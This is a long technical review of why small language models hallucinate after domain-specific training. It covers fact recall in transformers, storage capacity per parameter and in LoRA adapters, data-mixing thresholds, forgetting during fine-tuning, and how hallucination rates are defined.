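# Hallucination in small language models that learn large volumes of domain-specific knowledge: causes and mitigation

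## What small models store and what counts as a hallucination

A small language model has up to about ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Companies and research groups often train these models further on specialised text, such as medical papers, financial reports or a software manual, so that they can answer questions about the subject. Some of their answers are false but written as fluently and confidently as the true ones. Most writers call a false statement of fact presented as true a hallucination, though some prefer confabulation.

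Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, on 1,260 question-answer pairs about Lamini, a software library for building language models. Then they asked whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, could also handle audio and video. The model answered that it could do so effectively and that Lamini's engine could learn from all three kinds of data. According to the reference answer, Lamini is not designed to process video directly and would need other software. GPT-4 wrote that reference by merging two question-answer pairs, so it could itself be wrong, but nothing in the model's reply would make a reader suspect an error. The model got 9 of 38 such merged questions wrong.

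### Training a model on a subject

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody enters facts one by one, but if a model learns to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", its weights hold that fact in some form.

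Pretraining is a first, very long round of this training on general text. Continued pretraining repeats the process on new text. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites PMC-LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on five passes through 4.9 million biomedical articles. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions or instructions paired with the desired answers, as in the Lamini experiment.

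Either kind of training can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing. Training a LoRA adapter takes less because the original weights stay fixed and only a small added set changes. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 (the rank sets its size) adds two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers between them, and the model adds their product to the original matrix. Porwal and colleagues used rank 64 and trained 1.16% of the model's parameters. Storage capacity, the number of bits of factual information that a set of weights can hold, limits what any of these methods can achieve.

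Knowledge injection, in the strict sense, is any method meant to add a body of facts to a trained model's weights. Song and colleagues use the term more widely and also count facts supplied in the prompt. That includes retrieval, which finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with it. Retrieval slows each answer and depends on how good the search is, but it avoids the retraining that a model answering from its weights needs when a fact changes.

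The most obvious reason to use a small model for domain knowledge is cost. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Compressed to 4 bits, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Porwal and colleagues chose the 7B size because an organisation with a modest set of documents would probably want something manageable. Running the model on a local device also keeps confidential questions within the organisation. Jung and Gonen (2026) point out in *PhantomBench* that privacy, safety or scarce resources can rule out web search, and that this tends to happen in high-stakes fields such as health and national security. The model must then answer questions closed-book, meaning from its weights with no document supplied.

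### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each position separately.

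Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, follows the words "Michael Jordan plays" through these layers:

1. Early attention carries the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that a single position now represents the whole name.
2. Feed-forward layers at that position respond to the combined name and add associations stored in their weights, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls.
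3. Later attention carries the relevant association to the position of "plays", where the model predicts "basketball".

The middle step resembles a lookup in a key-value store, a database that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. A feed-forward layer takes a vector x and computes W₂ σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a function that suppresses weak results. Each row of W₁ acts as a key, because its product with x is large when x resembles it. The matching column of W₂ is the value, which the layer adds to the vector in proportion to the match. Beckmann's version is idealised, with one neuron per feature. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so many facts share the same weights.

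The evidence for this account comes from experiments that disable parts of a working model. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both now old, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which state what the prompt asks about the subject, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

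They also looked at which words the vector at the end of the name pointed to. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL" and "quarterback", although the prompt had supplied only the name. Early feed-forward layers added most of this information. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, picked out the final answer in about 70% of cases. These heads often stored associations themselves, so the feed-forward layers are not the only place where the model stores facts.

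Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe the same sequence, in which attention gathers the name at its last token, feed-forward layers act as the database, and a late attention layer selects the attribute. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) supports the same division of roles and proposes that larger models learn faster because their attention heads can pass more information to the feed-forward layers.

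The three steps are a good working account of GPT-style models but a rougher guide to other transformers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers at the last token of the name. This difference matters in practice because Qwen models are common in research on small models. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer in which the vectors for the names carried the facts, and the feed-forward part only selected the requested attribute.

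A transformer's last step turns its final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Some token is therefore always the most likely, whether or not any stored key matched the name. "I don't know" is another sequence of tokens, and the model produces it only if training has made it likely enough.

### Four ways to get a fact wrong

A model can answer a closed-book question falsely for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. The simplest cause is that the model never stored the fact. Porwal and colleagues tested a trained model on 16 Lamini functions and parameters whose names do not reveal their purpose, such as "test_cache". The model could describe only 3 of the 16, and it could not name any of those three when the researchers described the task.

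The model initially did better on 23 items with descriptive names, such as "cancel_job", and described 20 of them acceptably. It also produced nine of those names when the researchers described the task. However, it chose only one of the nine correctly from among similar names, which suggests that it had been inferring the meaning from the name. These tests cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it has stored but cannot retrieve.

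Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make that separation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in text resembling its training text, and a recall failure occurs when the model has encoded a fact but cannot give it in answer to differently worded questions. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. More training text would be a poor remedy for this, since the fact is already in the weights.

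Learning new facts can also make a model get old ones wrong. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a model that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece, and the model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It did not make these mistakes when the invented place had a code for a name, Loc_fcfb42. A model has forgotten a fact if it gave the fact correctly before further training but no longer can. Forgetting is called interference when it is caused by overlap between the model's internal representations of new and old facts.

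The remaining failure is one of abstention, where the model guesses when it should have declined to answer. Jung and Gonen made up more than 62,000 terms and names that do not occur in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", and asked models about them. They counted any answer that treated such a term as real as a hallucination.

Specialised training had mixed effects on hallucination. BioMistral 7B, a biomedical model, hallucinated on 76% of questions about invented medical terms, against 67% for the general model it came from. SaulLM-7B, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, against 64% for its base model. But MedGemma 4B, another medical model, had a rate of 47%, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. Large models also guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, with about 600 billion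 parameters, gave three different wrong dates for one researcher's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if known.

Any gap in a model's memory can lead to a hallucination if the model guesses instead of acknowledging the gap. Even an answer that acknowledges the gap can contain false claims. When Jung and Gonen asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that no such incident was widely known, then described a fictitious 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport. They checked 64 answers that counted as declining and found false claims in 11.

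### Two hallucination rates, and a narrower count

Definitions of hallucination also differ. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes anything factually wrong, logically contradictory or made up without a reliable basis. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for numbers in a summary that the source text does not support. Li and Liu fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 1,000 examples of financial prose, and the rate of invented money figures in its summaries rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. Phrases such as "USD 3.3 billion" turned up in summaries of unrelated texts. The model failed to stick to the document it was given, which a closed-book test would not detect.

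For closed-book questions, definitions of the hallucination rate differ mainly in the denominator. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 45 wrongly, and declines 15. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 45%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides them by the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 45 out of 60, or 75%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, also uses this second denominator. Both are valid, but they measure different things. The first rate measures how often a user will get a false answer. The second measures how often the model gives a false answer, rather than declining, when it does not have the right one.

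The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that further training brings the same model to 60 right, 35 wrong and 5 declined:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 45% | 35% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 87.5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 53% | 37% |

The model now gives more true answers and fewer false ones, but one of its hallucination rates has gone up because the model almost never declines to answer anymore. The last row is the conditional error rate that *When Should LLMs Abstain?* reports alongside its main figure.

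Real models can match the reference equally often but hallucinate at different rates, because one declines to answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference descriptions on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. As a share of only the questions where the model didn't match the reference, the hallucination rates are 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

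Grading also affects the measured hallucination rate. In one question, Jackson and colleagues ask for the heating value of coal coke, with a reference answer of 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, so it is included in the denominator of their hallucination rate but not the numerator. In PhantomBench, by contrast, no question has a correct answer, and the two main rates are equal.

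A few studies count hallucinations much more narrowly. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination, in a footnote, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition suits their aim of measuring damage to old knowledge. But if the model in the example above had already missed 35 of the 45 questions it got wrong, only the other 10 would count. The false claim about Lamini and video would probably not count either, since Porwal and colleagues chose Lamini because it was unlikely to appear in Llama-2's pretraining data. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate by this definition and still get most questions about its new subject wrong.

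## How many facts fit in a small model or an adapter

If a model has no room for a fact, more training will not help it learn that fact. If small models regularly run out of room, that alone would explain many of their false answers about a new subject, and only a larger model or a narrower subject would help. It is hard to test this with real documents, because nobody knows how many separate facts a textbook contains or how many of them a model had already learned elsewhere. Researchers who measure storage capacity therefore often use invented facts.

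### Counting bits with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random from fixed lists. It wrote the biographies in English, using 50 templates for each kind of sentence, and shuffled the sentences, so a model was almost never trained on the same text twice.

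Because the attributes are drawn at random, their information is easy to count. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a university from a list of 300 takes 8.2 bits, and a birth date from 67,200 possible dates takes 16.0. All the attributes together take 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more.

Models often learn a fact only partly, and the count allows for that. If a trained model gives the correct value a probability p, it has stored

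log₂ n − log₂(1/p)

bits of the fact. A model that guesses blindly among the 300 universities has p = 1/300 and scores zero. One that is certain of the right university scores the full 8.2 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half scores 7.2. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these scores over all the people and divided by the number of parameters.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact (counting every appearance, in any wording), models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Deep, narrow models did as well as shallow, wide ones, and removing all the feed-forward layers made no difference. When the facts amounted to at most 1.8 bits per parameter, models got nearly all of them right.

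At 2 bits per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined contain. That comparison is much less certain than the measured 2 bits per parameter, because it assumes that the 20.5 billion words in those sources hold, on average, less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

Two bits per parameter is also a best case, reached with 1,000 exposures per fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. With this shorter training, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral architectures, because their more complex feed-forward layers are harder to train.

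Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits, as is done to run models on a laptop, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. That figure is a maximum, so a model that stores far less than its capacity may not lose anything. The researchers suggest that rounding during training instead of afterwards might preserve more capacity.

Junk text reduced capacity the most. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies from a separate pool of 100 million people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. This cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. With 300 exposures, capacity was still only a third of what it was with 100 exposures and no junk.

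The loss was caused by the variety of the junk, not its volume. When the same seven-eighths repeatedly described only 1,000 people, no useful facts were lost. Marking every useful passage with a special token also reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. In practice, the marker could be the name of the website a passage came from.

### Other ways of measuring

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on real facts from a register of ten million companies and measured the largest set of facts of which a model could reproduce 95% exactly. The size of this set grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. Models trained for fewer than about 35 passes memorised almost nothing accurately.

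Lu and colleagues used a similar line for Wikidata, a public database of some 15 billion facts, to estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, or 67 per fact, to memorise all of it in 100 passes. This is a very long extrapolation, because their models had at most half a billion parameters.

Duplication may take up part of that capacity. Lu and colleagues trained models to give a company's registration number from its name and its name from the number. Learning both directions for the same companies took as much capacity as learning unrelated facts. A model that must answer questions in both directions may therefore need to store each fact twice.

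Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random data instead of facts. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. Because the strings are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The total amount memorized rose with the number of strings until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

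Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound, because models might store more with a better training method. Their figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, probably because their models learned only strings and did not need to learn English. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is safer for planning, since specialised documents consist of sentences.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with carefully tuned training settings and up to 40,000 exposures. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier researchers found a linear relationship because they trained their models too briefly and tuned too little.

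The criticism of training length is fair, but the result does not mean that facts take up almost no space. Basareh and colleagues count separately the table that holds one vector for every name, which grows with the number of facts in their experiments. Random facts cannot be compressed, so most of the information must be in this table. When a company adapts an existing model, the table does not grow, because the model represents new names with tokens it already has.

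*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 existing open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. These included when an institution was founded and what a little-known computer scientist works on. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, closely enough for Li to estimate a model's size from its score to within a factor of about three.

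Li also found no measurable improvement over time in how many facts models hold for their size. Small models have become much better at reasoning, so a recent one may seem as capable as a much larger model from a few years ago, but it will still score like other models its size on obscure facts.

### Ten million facts in a one-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company's technical archive contains 10 million facts worth 30 bits each, or 300 million bits in total. A one-billion-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 2 billion bits, so the archive would take up 15% of that capacity. Even if general knowledge already filled half of the model, there would be plenty of room for the archive.

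Whether the model would learn the archive is another matter. Here is the same sum under the conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested:

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | 30-bit facts that fit in one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 67 million |
| 1,000 exposures, no junk, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 23 million |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 33 million |
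| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 17 million |
| 300 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.33 | 11 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 1.7 million |

In the last row the archive no longer fits, though the model is the same size and sees each fact 100 times.

Even 100 exposures per fact require a lot of training text. If stating a fact takes about 15 tokens, stating 10 million facts once takes 150 million tokens, and stating them 100 times takes 15 billion. Real archives also repeat the basics thousands of times but mention many details only once. A finding stated in a single sentence would have appeared only five times during PMC-LLaMA's five passes through its medical articles.

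*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of uneven coverage in released models. The researchers asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked the answers automatically. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Models below a certain size filled in the citation format with invented details instead of garbling real references. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

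More repetition does not always help. Companies usually mix general web text into specialised training data, because a model trained only on specialised text loses some of its general ability. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on 320,000 invented biographies mixed with educational web pages in varying proportions. When biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the model learned almost none of them. Above about 30%, accuracy began to climb.

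Gu and colleagues then kept the share at 20% and trained for 16 times as long, until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still close to zero. A simple lack of capacity cannot explain this, because the biographies contain only about 15 million bits, at about 47 bits each, which is roughly a tenth of what the model could store at 2 bits per parameter.

Their explanation is that training spends capacity wherever it reduces prediction error most. Say the error on web text falls as C + A·M^(−α), where M is the capacity spent on it and C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then reduces the error by αA·M^(−α−1). Spending that unit on a fact reduces the error roughly in proportion to f, the fact's share of the training text. The fact is therefore worth learning only if

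f > αA·M^(−α−1), approximately.

A small model can still improve so much on web text that rare facts never reach this threshold. Training for longer does not change f, which is why the 3,000 exposures had no effect.

The formula also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.28 on their web text, which gives an exponent of 1.28. When they tested models directly, they found an exponent of 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs each fact to be about 14 times as frequent.

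A larger experiment is close in size to the imaginary archive. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on 1.28 million biographies, which contained 6.4 million facts. The model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training text, but got 80% right when they made up 40%. Extrapolating to 10 million facts and a billion parameters puts the threshold for learning at very roughly a fifth of the training text. If a company's archive made up only 5% of the text, the model could train for months and still learn little of it.

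One remedy is to remove some facts from the training data. With the same 410-million-parameter model, keeping a random 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping 62.5% left every biography below the threshold, and accuracy stayed near zero.

The other remedy is to state facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues condensed real Wikipedia biographies to a line with name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full text during continued pretraining. When the added lines were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. Facts in real collections vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so the jump would probably be less abrupt than with invented people, but individual facts could still fall below the threshold.

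### What an adapter can hold

A parameter in a LoRA adapter could in principle store less information than one in a full model, because it acts only through frozen weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, July 2026) applied the random-string method to adapters. On a very small model of 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 with full-model training. Higher-rank adapters stored more per parameter, with 2.4 bits at rank 1 and 3.4 at rank 16.

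With about the same number of parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter can change the vector at a given position directly, while an attention adapter has to work through averages over earlier positions. The attention adapters on Qwen were sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap on that model.

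At the estimated 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on every layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, which has about 40 million parameters, could hold about 80 million bits, or 2.7 million facts of 30 bits each. The hypothetical archive of 10 million facts would not fit, but a product manual or a company's internal policies would use only a tiny fraction of the capacity.

Filling an adapter to capacity is a bad idea, however. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B with different numbers of random strings:

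| Strings in training | Bits to learn per parameter | Share of bits stored | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 93% | 1.9 |
| 3,200 | 4.1 | 54% | 2.2 |
| 6,400 | 8.2 | 0% | 0 |

The capacity figure of 2.2 bits comes from the third row, where the adapter had lost nearly half of what it was supposed to learn. An adapter that has to retain 98% stores half as many bits per parameter. The last row shows zero because training never got any string below the 704 bits of a blind guess, and the method doesn't count progress short of that.

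### Room to spare, and wrong answers anyway

Capacity measured in bits includes partial knowledge, which may not be enough to answer a question correctly. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's birth dates have 200 possible years, 12 months and 28 days. A model that has stored the year and month but not the day has 11.2 of the 16 bits in a full date, but it would give the correct date only one time in 28. Otherwise, it would give a plausible but false date.

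Tan and colleagues found something similar when they hid random eight-digit numbers in ordinary fine-tuning data for a small adapter. After 12 exposures, the adapter had stored an average of 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in each number. The missing 7.5 bits amount to a choice among about 180 numbers. After 48 exposures, it had stored 23.8 bits. So an adapter can learn a few facts in far fewer than the 1,000 exposures it takes to fill a whole model, but after only a few repetitions it may have stored most of a fact rather than all of it.

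Too little training can also be mistaken for too little capacity. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) used adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 to teach two eight-billion-parameter models invented phone books and deliberately false statements. At each rank, accuracy held up as they added material, then dropped sharply. Higher-rank adapters could hold more before accuracy dropped, but adapters of about rank 4 learned the most per parameter. As in Tan's experiments, adapters on feed-forward layers did better than adapters on attention layers.

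Back and colleagues' result for rank 4 seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that storage per parameter kept rising up to rank 16, possibly because Back and colleagues used too little material to fill even a rank-4 adapter. They used at most 20,000 tokens, which is 340,000 bits at 17 bits per token, the most that Llama's vocabulary allows. By Tan and colleagues' figures, a rank-4 adapter on a model of this size could hold about 20 million bits.

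Back and colleagues' adapters broke down with over 98% of their capacity unused. Every adapter was trained for 1,500 steps regardless of the amount of material, so each added fact left less training for the others. The saturation point they found probably measures how much an adapter can learn in a short, fixed training run, which may be more useful in practice than knowing its total capacity.

Splitting the material among several adapters is one way around the limit. On a 64,000-token phone book, eight rank-4 adapters did better than one rank-32 adapter of the same total size when the researchers always switched on the right one. On questions about research papers, a search program had to choose the adapter, and the split system sometimes did worse than a single adapter.

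Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used more ordinary facts and questions. They took facts that Llama-3.1-8B never got right from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and trained rank-1 adapters on them for ten passes. The adapters learned all the new facts when there were 500. With 3,000 they learned 98%, but this fell to 48% when the researchers added ten facts that the model already knew for every new one.

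An adapter of this kind has about 1.8 million parameters, enough to store about 3.5 million bits. Three thousand facts of 30 bits each take up 90,000 bits, less than 3% of that capacity. The adapter also saw each new fact ten times in both cases. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that the extra facts slowed learning and that ten passes were no longer enough. They asked about the facts in the wording used for training, so even the high scores show only that the adapter had encoded them.

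Before training, the model always answered 2,732 of the test questions correctly. After it learned 500 new facts, with one familiar fact mixed in for each, it never answered 802 of those questions correctly. Most of the lost facts were of the same general type as the new ones, such as facts about populated places. An overfull adapter cannot explain this forgetting, but researchers still disagree about whether a shortage of capacity causes forgetting in other settings.

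Training on a small set of facts could make the model overuse one answer. One adapter trained on ten facts made the model answer with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, also fell, especially when the researchers added ten paraphrases or ten familiar facts for each new fact.

The model also stopped declining to answer. Originally it declined 3,189 of the 21,036 test questions, saying that it could not find or verify the information. With one new fact it declined 758, and with ten it declined none. It consistently got only about 23 of the originally declined questions right.

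## A 44-million-parameter model that begins to hallucinate as it learns

Many of the wrong answers in the adapter experiments came from models with plenty of unused capacity. To find out how such answers arise, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch and measured its knowledge throughout training. It had only 44 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, so they could repeat the training hundreds of times under different conditions.

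They adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's method and trained the model on biographies of about 64,000 invented people, each with six random attributes. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, they used 20 of these in training and kept five for testing, so the model could not score well by memorising sentences. Every sentence gave the name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics".

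In the standard run, the model was trained on about 32 biographies of each person. The facts came to about 59 bits per person, or 3.8 million bits in all. That is about 4% of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the hallucinations.

The main measurement is the loss, log₂(1/p), where p is again the probability of the correct value. A model that has learned which values occur but nothing about any individual has a loss of 7.6 bits on a university chosen from 200, and about 9.8 bits on average over the six attributes. Zucchet and colleagues call this average the "no knowledge" baseline. A loss below the baseline means the model has learned something about particular people, and a loss above it means the model's predictions are more confident than what it has learned justifies.

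### A plateau before the first facts

Training went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learned the general statistics of the attributes and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, with accuracy near zero. Finally, the model began to link individuals to their own attributes, and accuracy climbed. The same phases appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in one that used a recurrent layer instead of attention.

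The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. A single biography gives the model no evidence that a name predicts anything. That evidence comes only when the same person appears again with the same university, and doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears.

The attention layers were changing during the loss plateau. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than untrained ones, because they gave more weight to the words for the type of attribute than to the name. Until attention links the name to the place where the answer belongs, the error signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words, and the feed-forward layers learn slowly.

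*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to calculate the delay. The model receives a sequence of T tokens, each represented by d numbers, and only one token is relevant. Attention is spread equally at first, so the relevant token gets a share of 1/T. The weights have to learn something from this faint signal before attention can improve, and then better weights and better attention reinforce each other. The time to escape the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d, or to T√d/B if the relevant token appears B times in the sequence.

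### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the biography model on 16,000 people left out of its training data. Soon after the plateau ended, the loss on these people rose above the baseline, just as the loss on people in the training data fell below it. The model began to make confident false predictions as it acquired knowledge.

A loss above the baseline means the model is overconfident. Suppose, for example, that it picks one of 200 universities at random, gives a stranger a 90% chance of having attended it, and divides the other 10% evenly among the rest. It will be right one time in 200, and its average loss will be 10.9 bits, compared with 7.6 if it gave every university equal odds.

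Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data. In the broader sense, the model hallucinated from the start, since its most likely answer about almost anyone was wrong during the plateau, but it became confident only as it gained knowledge. The model also had no examples of declining to answer, so the best it could have done for an unfamiliar person was to spread its probability evenly across the possible answers.

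Overlapping names are a likely cause. The program drew first and middle names from a list of 900 and surnames from a list of 1,000, so the model had seen the parts of a stranger's name before, and they could partly match the stored keys of people in the training set. Zucchet and colleagues do not establish which people in the training set influence the model's answer about a stranger. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that in an idealised memory with limited space, the most efficient strategy gives high confidence to some false statements, even after perfect training. This theorem is probably not the main explanation for the biography model's errors, because that model had space to spare, but it is more relevant to a model that is nearly full.

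The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen. Its top prediction had a lower average probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. A program could therefore detect some hallucinations by flagging low-confidence answers. But the gap is an average over thousands of people, so a single answer may fall on the wrong side of any cut-off. A cut-off would probably also reject true answers about rarely mentioned people, whom the model has learned only weakly. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the gap would narrow if the model had to store more people in the same number of neurons, but they did not test this directly.

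### Teaching the model new people

Next, they fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed, though it had learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more of them. With longer training the model learned the new facts, but by then it had lost much of its old knowledge. Some original facts survived even where the average loss had returned almost to the baseline.

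Replay, which mixes old training data into the new, reduced the final damage and restored some of the lost facts, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

The harm came from training on new people, since further training on familiar ones was safe. In another run, the model had seen 120,000 people too rarely to learn them well and got about 50% of their attributes right. Fine-tuning on these people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70% without a collapse.

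Zucchet and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the feed-forward layers, because attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning and the model still attended to the right words. They also built a tiny network with no attention, just one layer of 256 neurons that matched random keys to 30 possible values. After it had learned 8,192 pairs, they taught it new ones and saw the same behaviour. Recall of the old pairs collapsed quickly, adding more new pairs did more harm, and replay helped partially. This shows that feed-forward memory alone can produce the pattern, though other parts of the full model may also have contributed.

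Attention does seem to matter in other settings. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about invented people. When every training question of one type, such as those about universities, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on the same type of question about familiar people fell by more than half. Its attention to names also fell. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the errors. On real questions from Wikidata, however, the penalty reduced errors even though attention to names fell further, so attention to names cannot be the whole cause. The two studies may disagree because their training tasks differed. Zucchet's new biographies looked just like the old ones, whereas Dang's model was learning to answer questions and learning new facts at the same time.

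The old facts may also still have been in the model. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then added questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 steps. But even at the end of the new training, briefly retraining the model on half of the old questions let it answer about 96% of the other half. Most of the facts were still in the weights, but the model had lost the ability to produce them on request.

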